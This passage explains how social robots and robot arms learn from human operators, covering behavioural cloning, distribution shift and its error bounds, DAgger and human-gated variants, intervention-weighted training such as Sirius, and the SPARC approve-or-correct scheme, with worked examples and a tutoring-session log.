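Most later projects ask the model for a decision only at selected moments rather than every 100 milliseconds, so most of the waiting is already removed when learning begins.

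Clark-Turner and Begum asked for one decision per turn of a greeting exercise in both *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning of Behavioral Intervention Delivery by a Robot from Demonstration* (2017) and its follow-up, *Deep Reinforcement Learning of Abstract Reasoning from Demonstrations* (2018). In *Let's move on* (2025), a study of robot-led group discussions, the models decided at the end of each utterance whether to change the subject. In *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a café robot make its decisions when somebody glanced at it or when it came close to them.

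| Work | What the model predicts | Recorded data | Who supplied the right answers | How it was tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knox and colleagues | Which of 30 actions to take in each tenth of a second | Sessions with 29 children | The operator, during the session | Live, 85 children in three groups |
| Clark-Turner and Begum, 2017 | The next step in a greeting exercise | 207 usable recordings of 11 students | The operator, during the session | Recordings of people left out of training |
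| Clark-Turner and Begum, 2018 | Whether to prompt, praise or end | 346 video clips of 6 adults | The operator, during the session | Live, 8 adults |
| *Let's move on* | Whether a change of subject is needed, appropriate or inappropriate | 2,459 utterances from 25 groups | One researcher, from video | Held-out recordings |
| Bu and colleagues | Whether to approach, leave or keep testing a person's interest | 106 approaches in a café | Two experts, from video | Replayed recordings |

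The greeting exercise comes from behavioural therapy for autistic children. The robot says hello and waits. If the child greets it back, the robot offers praise. If not, it prompts the child ("say hi to me"), and after repeated failures it ends the session. Because the robot always waits for a fixed time before choosing an action, it doesn't need a "do nothing" action. The fixed wait also slows the interaction. In the live test, about 13 seconds passed between actions, even if the person had said hello at once.

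Clark-Turner and Begum trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes in camera images, movement and sound and estimates a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action. The value stands for the reward the robot can expect from that action and everything after it. The training target is

*y* = *r* + 0.9 × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ the next state and *a*′ any action available there. Such networks usually learn by trying things out. This one learned entirely from recordings, with a reward of 1 for correctly praising or ending and 0.2 for a correct prompt.

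Under these rewards, a prompt followed by a correct ending is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, which is more than praising straight away. The robot did prompt people who had already greeted it, and before the first prompt it praised correctly in only 29.5% of cases. Clark-Turner and Begum suspected that the higher reward for longer exchanges was the cause, and expected more training to correct it. Behavioural cloning avoids this problem because it only predicts what the operator would do and needs no rewards for the actions.

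In the live test the robot chose correctly 67.8% of the time. It was right in 95.8% of cases when the person did nothing, but averaged only 49% across the six kinds of proper greeting. It did fairly well with a spoken hello and badly with a wave, which varies more from person to person. It chose correctly for 25% of waves without eye contact and 6.3% of waves with eye contact. The training examples had counted eye contact alone as a failure to respond, and Clark-Turner and Begum think the network may have learned to treat eye contact itself as a sign of failure. All the participants were adults without autism, so the results also don't show how well the robot would work with the children it was designed to teach.

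In the 2017 version, accuracy depended heavily on which student was tested. The researchers left out each of the 11 students in turn, trained the network on the other ten, and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy averaged 62.8%, against 43.3% for choosing at random. The abstract gives a figure of more than 80%, but the network reached that level only on the best student's recordings (83.3%), and on the worst student's it did no better than chance. A therapist considering such a robot would want to know the average and worst results, since either could apply to the next patient.

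Models of conversation also have difficulty with unfamiliar people. Miniota and colleagues mention a recurrent network that Lala, Inoue and Kawahara applied to operator-controlled conversations, and its performance varied with the kind of dialogue. A recurrent network reads its input in order and retains information from earlier inputs, which suits speech and movement.

*Let's move on* compared two recurrent networks with simpler models at deciding when to move a discussion on, which operators usually do by hand. A robot moderated groups of two or three people who were brainstorming about robots in the home. In the original sessions, its rule was to move on once the group had talked for 60 seconds and everyone had then been silent for two seconds. One of the researchers later watched the videos and labelled each moment two seconds after an utterance ended. The labels therefore reflect the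 opinion of an observer who was under no pressure to act.

The models received the sound of the voices, but not the words, along with the participants' gestures, posture and head direction, from two seconds before the end of each utterance to two seconds after. They were better than simple rules at recognising when a change of subject would be inappropriate, and the voice alone worked about as well as voice and body together.

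The test data contained equal numbers of moments that called for a change of subject and moments that didn't, but real discussions don't have this balance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model judges 80% of each kind of moment correctly. On a balanced test, 80% of its changes of subject are correct. In a discussion where only 10 of 100 moments call for a change, it makes 8 of those changes but also interrupts at 18 of the other 90 moments, so fewer than a third of its changes are correct. Rebalancing the data helps a model learn, but scores from a rebalanced test are a poor guide to how often the robot will annoy people.

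### Testing a ready-made model on operated sessions

Bu and colleagues used their recordings mainly to test a model that others had already trained. Their robot was a rubbish bin on wheels, which a researcher steered by joystick from a corner of a university café among the lunchtime crowd for five days. They tested whether a vision-language model, a large model trained to interpret images or video and answer in words, could judge who wanted to throw something away.

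The joystick log was unsuitable as a set of good examples because the operator had deliberately driven up to people from behind and interrupted conversations to provoke as many kinds of reaction as possible. A policy cloned from it would copy this rude behaviour. Two experienced operators therefore went through the video in two-second segments and marked whether the robot should approach, leave or keep probing (moving gently closer to see how the person responded). They agreed well on when a decision was possible (0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Where they disagreed, the team used the earlier moment, which biases the labels towards making the robot slightly forward.

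The team used the café data to train only one small part of the system, a detector for the quick head turn people make when they notice the robot. It classified 35 of 45 test clips correctly. The system uses it to decide when to query the large model, which is slow and costs money. In the 30 test encounters, the detector cut the number of queries from 487 to 129. Bu and colleagues call this an order-of-magnitude reduction, but it is slightly less than a factor of four.

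For each query the large model, Gemini Flash 2.5, described the scene five times. One version of the system took a vote across these descriptions to decide whether the person wanted the robot, and kept probing if they disagreed too much. The other version checked contradictions between the descriptions against the video. Both versions described the person's behaviour correctly in 60% of the 108 usable clips that a glance had triggered, and chose an acceptable action in 73% or 74%, depending on the version, so some of the misreadings were evidently harmless. The voting version kept probing out of uncertainty in 22 clips, and the expert thought this appropriate in only 10.

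That expert had also helped to label the recordings, and read the model's descriptions while judging its choices. A well-written description can make a doubtful decision look reasonable, so I would want someone to repeat the scoring without seeing the descriptions. Bu and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not compare the system with simple rules. A robot that always chose "keep probing", the café robot's equivalent of "do nothing", would also have scored above zero. Without knowing that score, it is hard to say how much of the 74% reflects social judgement.

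A ready-made model avoids the shortage of data that affected the greeting robot. It needs no new training for each user, and an expert can read its explanations. However, the test used recordings, in which people were reacting to the operator's driving. If the model chooses to leave after four seconds, the video still shows the robot moving closer, and the person's frown is a reaction to an approach that the model would have stopped.

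## Why small errors build up, and how corrections help

The people in the café recordings could not react to the model's choices, but people do react to a robot that acts for itself, so each of its actions helps to determine the state it faces next. Suppose the food-chain tutor has learned from an operator who never interrupts a child who is thinking. The tutor misreads a pause and says "Keep going!", and the child loses track and stops playing. No demonstration contains a child whom the robot has just interrupted, so the policy has no reliable basis for choosing its next action. The robot may take the new pause for discouragement and speak again.

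Distribution shift is the difference between the states in the training data and those the robot reaches when it acts on its own. A skilled operator can make it worse, because an operator who makes few mistakes provides few examples of how to recover from them.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) showed the effect in two video games. In a kart race on a track floating in space, a program trained by behavioural cloning on a person's steering kept falling off. More demonstration laps did not help, because they were nearly alike and contained little about recovering from a mistake. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the demonstrations did not show how to get free.

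### How fast the errors grow

Let *T* be the number of steps in a session and *ε* the probability that the policy makes a mistake in a state of the kind the operator reaches. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and *J* is the expected total cost. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010), the regret bound for ordinary supervised imitation grows with the square of the session length. As Ross and colleagues restate it,

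*J*(learned policy) ≤ *J*(operator) + *T*²*ε*.

There are *T* occasions for a first mistake, each with probability *ε*, and a mistake can spoil up to *T* steps.

Suppose a policy has a 1% error rate and, after one mistake, never gets back to familiar states and does everything wrong. In a session of 100 steps, it will get about 37 steps wrong on average. Step *t* is right only if no mistake has happened so far, which has probability 0.99^*t*, and adding up 1 − 0.99^*t* over the session gives the expected number of wrong steps. If the policy recovers at once from every mistake, that number is 100 × 0.01 = 1.

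The quadratic growth is easier to see at lower error rates. With a 0.1% chance of error per step and no recovery, a 100-step session contains about 4.9 wrong steps on average and a 200-step session about 18.8, so doubling the session's length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps. With immediate recovery, the number only doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2.

Ross and colleagues also give the condition for the better case:

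*J*(learned policy) ≤ *J*(operator) + *uTε*.

Here *ε* is the error rate in the states the learner itself reaches, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the operator takes over straight afterwards. Keeping the total cost low therefore requires a policy that acts correctly in the bad states it gets into, which it can learn through training. The operator must also be able to recover from a wrong action, and more training does not change whether that is possible. If one wrong action ruins the rest of the session even with the operator in charge, *u* is about as large as *T*, and the total cost can again grow with the square of *T*.

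More recent theory is more favourable to behavioural cloning. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed how much worse the learner performs than the operator after a given number of demonstrated sessions, instead of starting from a given error rate. They studied training that maximises the probability of the recorded actions, which is how logistic regressions like those of Knox and colleagues learn. The learner's shortfall grows only in proportion to session length if the operator always picks the same action in the same state, the same policy is used at every step, and the learner could in principle represent the operator's policy. Under these conditions, labelling the states the learner reaches brings no improvement without further assumptions.

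Operators of social robots are unlikely to meet those conditions. They respond to cues, such as sighs, that the log doesn't contain, so their choices look partly random to the learner. For such operators, Foster and colleagues find that the square is unavoidable in general, though it disappears under a condition similar to easy recovery. They also think the existing theory is too coarse to explain why interactive methods so often help in practice.

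### DAgger

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects the operator's answers in the states that the learner gets itself into:

1. The operator runs some sessions, and the algorithm fits a first policy to the demonstrations.
2. That policy controls the robot while the software records every state it reaches, including the bad ones.
3. The operator labels each of those states with the action they would have chosen there.
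4. The algorithm adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains the next policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the engineers keep the policy that does best in a final check.

In the kart game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. The *Mario* player also became much better than the cloned one. It did slightly better when the expert made some of the moves in the early rounds, possibly because the first policies otherwise filled the data with examples of Mario stuck in one place.

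DAgger helps most when the learner's actions strongly affect what it sees next. Ross and colleagues also used it to train a program that read handwritten words one letter at a time, using each guess as a clue to the next letter. Accuracy rose only from 83.6% to 85.5%, because the previous guess was a small part of the input and did not change the image of the next letter.

The method guarantees that, after enough rounds, one of the policies makes nearly as few mistakes in the states it visits as the best single policy could make on all the data collected. But if the robot lacks the information to choose well, even that best policy will be poor.

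### Why a live operator cannot label everything

The expert in *Mario* was a planning program, which could easily label 5,000 states per round. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that a person teaching a robot arm that makes 20 decisions a second would have to provide 600 labels for a 30-second task. For each label, the person has to estimate the exact movement the arm should have made. A ten-minute session with the birdbath robot would need 6,000 labels, one for each row.

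*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) raises the concern that the labels may also be poor, because people steer by watching how the car responds. If the learner controls the car while the driver supplies labels, the driver doesn't get this feedback. If control switches between them at random, the car seems to respond late, and the driver may overcorrect. In both cases, a half-trained policy is driving the car at least some of the time.

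Kelly and colleagues therefore let the operator decide who is in control, which is what "human-gated" means in the method's full name. The learner drives until the operator judges the situation unsafe. The operator then takes over, steers back to safety without interruption and returns control. Only the operator's actions during these recoveries enter the training data, so the labels come from someone who is driving. The operator does not have to label anything while the learner drives safely.

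Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car weaving between stationary vehicles. All the policies started from 10,000 demonstrated actions and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster than ordinary DAgger, which became unstable in later rounds as the learner gained more control. In a test with a real car and simulated obstacles, the policy trained by behavioural cloning collided once and left the road six times, the DAgger policy did each once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. The behavioural cloning and DAgger policies each drove only about a kilometre, and Kelly and colleagues treat the result as a reason for more testing. They also warn that the method is unsuitable where a person cannot recognise danger and react quickly.

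### Giving interventions more weight

HG-DAgger discards everything the robot did by itself. Mandlekar and colleagues argue that a policy trained only on human actions may behave quite differently from the one the operator was watching, and then make new mistakes where nobody has corrected it. Training on the robot's own actions as well keeps the next policy close to the last one, so that it continues to reach the situations where the operator has shown what to do.

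Their method keeps both kinds of data but draws equally from each in training, so if a log contains 9,000 rows of robot control and 1,000 of operator control, each operator row counts nine times as much as a robot row. They compared this with the alternatives on two simulated tasks, threading a rod through a ring and putting a pod into a coffee machine. Remote operators watched the arm in a web browser and took control by holding a button and moving a smartphone.

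| Training data | Threading: success | Coffee machine: success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 demonstrations | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Twice as much demonstration data | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| Demonstrations plus interventions only (HG-DAgger) | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Demonstrations, interventions and robot actions, unweighted | 74.7% | not tested |
| The same data, with interventions given half the weight | 87.3% | 87.5% |

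Every method except the first received the same amount of extra human control, so the improvement in the last row did not come from more work by the operators. Better data doesn't explain it either, because the researchers' weighting still achieved 87.3% and 85.6% success when applied to the data collected with HG-DAgger. The percentages are somewhat inflated because they come from the best version saved during each training run. The data also came from few operators, one for threading and three for coffee.

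Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, extended this idea in a system called Sirius. They reasoned that an operator takes over because the robot has just done something wrong, so a learner should not copy the robot's actions from just before an intervention. Their operator took about two seconds to react, in which time the robot took 15 actions, and Sirius gives those actions no weight. Interventions make up half of the weighted training data, the initial demonstrations keep the share they had before weighting, and the robot's other actions make up the rest.

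The weight of each row is the share its category should have divided by the share it has in the log. With invented shares for the log, the calculation looks like this:

| Kind of data | Share of the log | Share in training | Weight per row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Robot acting alone | 75% | 40% | 0.53 |
| Last two seconds before an intervention | 5% | 0% | 0 |
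| Interventions | 10% | 50% | 5 |

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two with a real arm, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. They report success rates 8% above those of the best earlier methods in simulation and 27% above on the real arm. The real-arm figures come from one training run per method and 32 trials. In simulation, performance peaked when interventions made up half of the training data. A smaller share made too little use of the corrections, and a larger one left too little variety in the data. The simulated robots also did at least as well when the system kept only 500 runs, discarding those with the fewest interventions first, as when it kept them all. This suggests that runs without trouble soon add little to training.

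Interventions became rarer from round to round, which Liu and colleagues present as a reduction in workload. They acknowledge that the frequency of interventions is only a partial measure of workload. Someone who intervenes for ten seconds in ten minutes controls the robot for less than 2% of the time but has to watch it for all ten minutes.

### What an intervention tells the learner

When an operator intervenes, they demonstrate what to do in a state that the robot reached by itself. The intervention also makes the robot's actions just before it suspect, while long stretches without any intervention are weak approval. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) uses all three signals in one method. It learns a value for each state and action, within limits set by when the operator does and doesn't intervene. In a driving task, it learned to avoid collisions from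 scratch with a few hundred samples, or about one minute of expert control. Mandlekar and colleagues object that the method works only with a fixed list of actions, which rules it out for their robot arm but would suit a social robot.

An operator's silence is stronger evidence that an action was good when the operator is attentive. As an invented example, suppose 10% of a robot's actions are bad, and an attentive operator stops 80% of the bad ones and mistakenly stops 2% of the good ones. Then 82% of the stopped actions are bad, compared with only 2.2% of those that pass. If a tired operator stops just 30% of the bad actions, 7.4% of those that pass are bad. This is not much better than the original 10%, so a learner that treats silence as approval will copy many mistakes.

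People also differ in when they step in, so *MILE* (2025) includes a model of when and how a person intervenes. In its user study, people first watched three runs to see what the robot could do, and then intervened about 30–40% of the time. The model predicted their interventions better than always predicting no intervention, and better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds. A long stretch without intervention is stronger evidence that the robot is doing well if the operator usually steps in early than if they tend to wait.

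The correction itself may not be very good either. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed real interventions on robot arms and found that people's corrections were often not the best available action. Its method encourages the robot to try what people showed it, but as interventions become rarer, this influence fades and the robot learns mainly from the reward for completing the task. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) assumes only that the operator's action is better than what the robot was doing. It compares what happened before and after the operator stepped in, and treats this as a preference between two ways of behaving. With 876 corrections from real users, such preferences were enough to learn useful estimates of what people valued.

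The moments before an intervention are also the ones to study if the robot is to recognise trouble by itself. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) trained one detector on states during human corrections and another on the robot-controlled states just before them. In ten new runs without a person, the first detector never fired, while the second fired in all ten. The first detector's failure is another example of distribution shift, because a robot working alone doesn't reach the states in which a person is already correcting it. The second detector didn't always fire at the right time, though. On a marker-insertion task, it caught 17 of the 36 moments at which people had started to correct the robot.

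According to *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), someone who has corrected a robot may assume that it won't make the same mistake twice. In later work, Spencer and colleagues make this assumption more likely to hold by changing the policy in the whole region around each intervention. With batch learning, such as Sirius-style weighted training, the robot repeats its mistakes until the next round of training, so the operator may not be able to tell which correction had an effect.

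### Robots that improve while they work

Newer systems often combine interventions with reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries actions and learns from a reward. Rewarding the robot for finishing the task allows it to become faster or more precise than the person who taught it. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced an influential example, HIL-SERL, which stores demonstrations and live interventions and learns from them together with the robot's own attempts. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) lists several successors that use human interventions to improve large ready-made robot models, but criticizes them for using reinforcement learning to learn a whole task at once instead of dividing it into stages.

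One such large model is π∗0.6, from the company Physical Intelligence. It is a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction in words and produces movements. For each task, engineers collect both the robot's unaided attempts and people's corrections. The system estimates how much better or worse each action was than expected, and the model learns with that estimate as an extra input, so it can learn from bad attempts without copying them. Physical Intelligence (2025) reports in *π∗0.6: a VLA That Learns From Experience* that the robot folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made espresso on a professional machine. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. These are the company's own measurements, and if the failure rate was high to begin with,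 the robot may still need someone nearby after it is halved.

The human input varies widely. In *ReF-HIL* (2026), a real arm started with 20 successful demonstrations for each of five tasks, including precision assembly and handling soft objects, and then learned from live corrections. *FlowCorrect* (2026) aims to make corrections smaller. The operator nudges the arm relative to its current position at a few moments, and the system adjusts a small part added to the model. The paper argues that full takeovers increase the operator's workload and turn the session back into remote control.

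*ARMADA* (2025) measured whether human operators have less to do over time. Its robots detect their own failures and share human help. Over three rounds, the rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius. But ARMADA needed more intervention than Sirius in the first round, so its rate had more room to fall.

Most of these results come from arms fixed to a table. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) extends the approach to whole-body manipulation, which is closer to what a humanoid has to do. It compares training on complete corrected runs with training on the interventions alone, a choice on which Mandlekar and colleagues differed from HG-DAgger. It also describes an earlier finding that operators should guide the robot back to a familiar state before completing the step for it, so that it learns to retry.

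### What changes when the robot talks to people

An arm that misses the slot can lift the pod and try again without harming the pod. But if a robot tells a child "That was easy!" after a long struggle, the child has heard it, even if the operator then has the robot apologise. In the linear bound, *u* may be large for such a remark, and later corrections cannot make it small. The two seconds that Sirius allows for a reaction are also long enough for the robot to finish the sentence. The main reason for letting the operator stop an action before it happens, as SPARC does, is that some actions cannot be undone.

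Some social mistakes are less serious. A badly timed "Well done" may be forgotten by the next turn, and people are used to repairing small misunderstandings. A social robot that acts once per turn also makes fewer decisions. With a 1% error rate and no recovery, a session of 40 decisions leads to about seven wrong ones, compared with 37 in a session of 100. At present, the basic error rate is often a bigger problem than the build-up of errors. The greeting robot chose wrongly in about a third of cases, so it would make many mistakes even if none led to another.

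Trials are also easier to repeat with robot arms and games than with social robots. The game returned the kart to the middle of the track after every fall, and Mandlekar and colleagues tested each saved policy 50 times. A child can't repeat a first lesson in the same way, because the child remembers the robot's last mistake, has learned something about food chains and may be bored. A second child won't have had the lesson, but if the new policy does better, the improvement may be due to the change of child. DAgger's repeated rounds are still possible, but each one requires real sessions with users who are affected by the robot's mistakes.

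The meaning of an intervention is less certain too. An operator who pulls an arm away from the rim of a coffee machine is stopping a robot that was about to fail, but when a teacher replaces "congratulate" with a hint, both may have been good choices. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) notes that people act on memory as well as on the current state, so even an expert may respond differently to the same state. Baraka and colleagues add that feedback can vary with the teacher's attention. A learner that marks every replaced action as wrong will gradually lose good behaviour. The before-and-after comparison is safer here because it records only that the teacher preferred the hint this time.

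The suspect moments are also harder to identify. If the teacher steps in because the robot has been silent for ten seconds, the silence may have been right for the first eight. Removing the last two seconds from the data would stop the robot from copying the mistake, but it would also remove evidence of when waiting becomes too long. The teacher may also step in just to add a remark that came to mind, when the robot has made no mistake.

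Reinforcement learning also needs a way to reward the robot. A camera can provide a reward within seconds by checking whether the pod is in the machine, but there is no comparable check for whether a hint helped a child understand. The child's smile or frown may not reflect whether the hint was good, and a test next week cannot show which of forty remarks helped.

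## How the robot proposes and the operator approves or corrects

SPARC replaces the missing reward with the operator's judgement by turning the operator's response to each proposal into a reward of +1 or −1.

An operator who approves a hint has already considered whether it is likely to help later. *Toward Supervised Reinforcement Learning with Partial States for Social HRI* (Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2017) therefore lets the algorithm treat each decision separately, without waiting for later results. But the robot then learns what the operator expects to help. If the operator is wrong about hints, the robot will be wrong in the same way, and nothing in the method will reveal the error.

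### One cycle

Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, describe how the food-chain tutor chose its actions:

1. Twice a second, the software describes the situation in 210 numbers between 0 and 1. They include each animal's energy, the distances between animals and how recently the child touched something.
2. The algorithm compares this state with earlier decisions and picks the most promising action. The robot has 655 actions, because moving one animal towards another counts as a separate action for each pair.
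3. If the action looks promising enough, it appears on the operator's tablet, which shows a copy of the game. Otherwise the robot proposes nothing.
4. The robot waits for a short time.
5. The algorithm stores the outcome and uses it from then on.

The operator can respond to a proposal in four ways:

| Operator's response | What the robot does | What the algorithm stores |
|---|---|---|
| Approves it | Acts at once | The action, with +1 |
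| Does nothing (passive acceptance) | Acts when the time runs out | The action, with +1 |
| Cancels it | Nothing | The action, with −1 |
| Chooses another action | Performs the chosen action | The chosen action, with +1 |

The robot tutor learned less than it could have from the case in the last row. When the operator replaced a proposal, the tutor learned only from the replacement and did not count this as evidence against the action it had proposed. This is cautious, since both actions may have been reasonable, but the robot may soon propose the same action again.

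The operator can also choose an action when the robot tutor has proposed nothing. At the start, this is the only way to make the robot act, because its memory is empty, so the first minutes are ordinary remote control.

Operators of the robot arms and cars stepped in after a movement had begun, when they could see where it was heading. A SPARC operator judges an action before it starts and has to imagine its effect. The robot also has to delay every action to give the operator time to object. In return, the operator can stop a bad remark before the child hears any of it.

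Approving actions in advance also changes what the robot can learn. When the operator cancels a proposal, the robot learns that the action is wrong in a state that occurs in the operator's own sessions, which it can't learn directly from a log of remote control. But if the operator prevents every bad remark, the robot never encounters the situations that would follow, so SPARC doesn't prepare it for the distribution shift it may face when it later works alone.

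### Learning from a few marked features

A robot that meets one child at a time cannot collect thousands of examples, so the tutor's algorithm learns more from each one. When the operator chooses an action, they also mark on the tablet what the decision depended on. If the operator moves the eagle towards the rat and marks both animals, the algorithm keeps only three numbers from the state for this decision: the eagle's energy, the rat's energy and the distance between them. Senft and colleagues call these three numbers a partial state.

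Each decision becomes a triple (*a*, *s*′, *r*) of an action, a partial state and a reward. To judge a new state *s*, the algorithm first computes how similar it is to each stored partial state:

Δ = 1 − (sum of (*s*′ᵢ − *s*ᵢ)² over the marked features) / *n*′,

where *n*′ is the number of marked features. For each action, it then finds the triple with the highest similarity and multiplies that similarity by the triple's reward:

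expected reward of *a* = Δ × *r*.

In the 2017 formulas, the action with the highest expected reward becomes the candidate. The 2019 tutor used an adapted version that proposed the candidate only if it passed a threshold. The algorithm updated this threshold after each decision, but the 2019 paper doesn't give the update rule.

Suppose the tutor has stored three decisions. "Recent feeding" is 1 just after an animal has eaten, then falls towards 0. All the numbers are invented.

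| Stored action | Mouse's energy | Distance from mouse to wheat | Recent feeding | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the mouse towards the wheat | 0.2 | 0.8 | not marked | +1 |
| Congratulate | not marked | not marked | 0.9 | +1 |
| Congratulate | not marked | not marked | 0.3 | −1 |

In the new state, the mouse's energy is 0.3, its distance from the wheat is 0.6 and recent feeding is 0.5.

For moving the mouse, the similarity is 1 − (0.1² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.975. The reward was +1, so the expected reward is 0.975.

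Of the two triples for congratulating, the approved one has a similarity of 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 and the cancelled one 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. The algorithm uses only the closer triple, so the expected reward is −0.96. An operator once cancelled a congratulation made about this long after a feeding, so the robot now avoids repeating it.

If the threshold is 0.9, the tablet shows "move the mouse towards the wheat". If the operator approves, the algorithm adds a fourth triple with an energy of 0.3, a distance of 0.6 and a reward of +1. If the operator cancels, the new triple has a reward of −1 instead. If the same state comes up again, this triple will match it perfectly and give the move an expected reward of −1. Congratulating will then be the best remaining option, but its expected reward of −0.96 is far below the threshold, so the robot will stay silent.

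Without the marks, the relevant features would barely affect the similarity. If all 210 numbers counted, two states could differ as much as possible in the mouse's energy and its distance from the wheat and still have a similarity of 1 − 2/210 ≈ 0.99, as long as everything else matched.

Marking too few features causes the opposite problem. A triple with one marked feature at 0.5 has a similarity of at least 0.9 to every state where that feature is between 0.18 and 0.82. With a threshold of 0.9, the robot would propose the triple's action for most of the feature's range. An operator in a hurry who marks one feature instead of three therefore teaches a much broader rule than they may intend.

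The robot can use the same marks to explain a proposal. In the 2017 design, blue circles appear around the animals that led the robot to propose an action. An operator who sees the wrong animals circled can correct the features without rejecting the action. Senft and colleagues warn that two people may understand the same circles differently, and that the operator may have relied on something the state does not contain. If a child's sigh prompted the decision, the operator cannot mark it on the tablet.

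The algorithm represents time only through features like "recent feeding". It also cannot propose an action that has no stored triple, so the tutor never tries an action that the operator hasn't done first.

### One minute with the 23rd child

Senft and colleagues published a log of the first minute of play with the 23rd of the 25 children in the teaching phase. The robot, which had been learning for 22 sessions, made eight proposals in that minute.

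| Time | What had just happened | Robot's proposal | Operator's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 s | The frog ate the fly | Congratulate | Refused after 1.0 s |
| 14.6 s | The fly ate an apple | Encourage | Approved after 2.3 s |
| 20.6 s | The snake ate the bird, then failed to eat wheat | Congratulate | After 2.8 s, moved the dragonfly towards the fly instead |
| 30.7 s | The dragonfly failed to eat an apple three times | Encourage | Refused after 1.1 s |
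| 34.7 s | The child picked up the wolf | Remind of the rules | Refused after 1.3 s |
| 38.3 s | The child picked up the grasshopper | Congratulate | After 6.1 s, moved the mouse towards the wheat instead |
| 51.4 s | The mouse ate wheat | Congratulate | Approved after 0.9 s |
| 54.4 s | The mouse ate more wheat | Congratulate | Refused after 1.7 s |

The log records the four refusals as "wait", which seems to be what the operator meant. She turned down the first congratulation at 7.6 seconds. The fly ate an apple at 8.0 seconds, and at 9.1 seconds she chose "congratulate" herself. She apparently wanted to praise the child, but later. A reward of −1 followed by +1 for the same action 1.5 seconds later can teach the robot this difference in timing only if the marked features include how recently an animal ate.

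The last refusal also seems to have been about timing, because the robot had congratulated the child two seconds earlier and another congratulation would have sounded mechanical.

Some proposals were out of date before the operator could answer them. The robot proposed a reminder of the rules, and 0.3 seconds later the child fed the wolf. At 20.6 seconds the robot proposed a congratulation, and while it was waiting on the tablet, the eagle ate the bird twice and the bird died. The operator replaced the proposal 0.1 seconds later.

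Her two replacements were hints. In the first, the robot moved the dragonfly towards the fly, but the child spent the next few seconds trying to feed the dragonfly an apple and was still trying at the end of the minute. In the second, the robot moved the mouse towards the wheat, and the child tried a butterfly on the wheat and then fed the mouse. Senft and colleagues use the second hint as an example of how the robot helped children discover new connections.

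The robot performed five actions. Two were its own proposals, two were replacements and one was the operator's unprompted congratulation. With plain remote control, she would have needed five button presses. Here she made nine, because she also had to refuse four proposals and chose to confirm two. One minute cannot represent a whole study, but it shows that a system that takes over decisions can still add to the operator's work.

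The operator does not seem to have passively accepted any of the eight proposals. The two approvals came after 2.3 and 0.9 seconds, while another proposal was still pending after 2.8 seconds, so she presumably pressed a button both times. The congratulation at 38.3 seconds is harder to interpret. In Senft and colleagues' supplement, the same log has a "reset" entry at 41.8 seconds, so the proposal may have disappeared from the tablet before the operator chose her replacement.

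### Approving beforehand or rewarding afterwards

In another approach, the robot acts first and a person then rates what it did. *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Senft, Baxter and colleagues, 2017) compared this approach with SPARC. Its 40 participants, most of whom knew little about robots or machine learning, taught a virtual robot to bake a cake. The robot had to put a bowl on the table, add two ingredients, mix them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven, which takes at least 28 actions. A serious mistake, such as putting the spoon in the oven, ended the attempt and reset the kitchen.

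The rating system followed an earlier method called interactive reinforcement learning. The teacher set a reward on a slider after an action, and if the reward was negative, the robot tried to undo the action. Teachers could draw the robot's attention to an object in front of it but could not tell it to move to another part of the kitchen.

With SPARC, the robot looked at the object or place it was about to use and waited two seconds. During that time, the teacher could click on something else to make the robot use that instead. Actions the teacher let pass earned a reward of 0.25, and actions the teacher chose earned 0.5. Both systems used the same learning algorithm, which keeps a value for each state-action pair.

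Each participant taught the robot in three lessons with one system and then three with the other, each lasting up to 25 minutes. Half began with SPARC. After each lesson, the robot tried to bake the cake alone. *SPARC*, a 2016 workshop paper by Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, gives the medians for the first lesson. The workload scores, from the 2017 paper, are averages from a questionnaire that participants filled in after three lessons with their first system.

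| | Rewards afterwards | SPARC |
|---|---|---|
| Steps the robot then completed alone (out of 6) | 0 | 6 |
| Teaching time | 16.3 min | 9.0 min |
| Failures during teaching | 9 | 3 |
| Teacher's inputs | 248 | 141 |
| Workload (higher is more demanding) | 12.9 | 8.95 |

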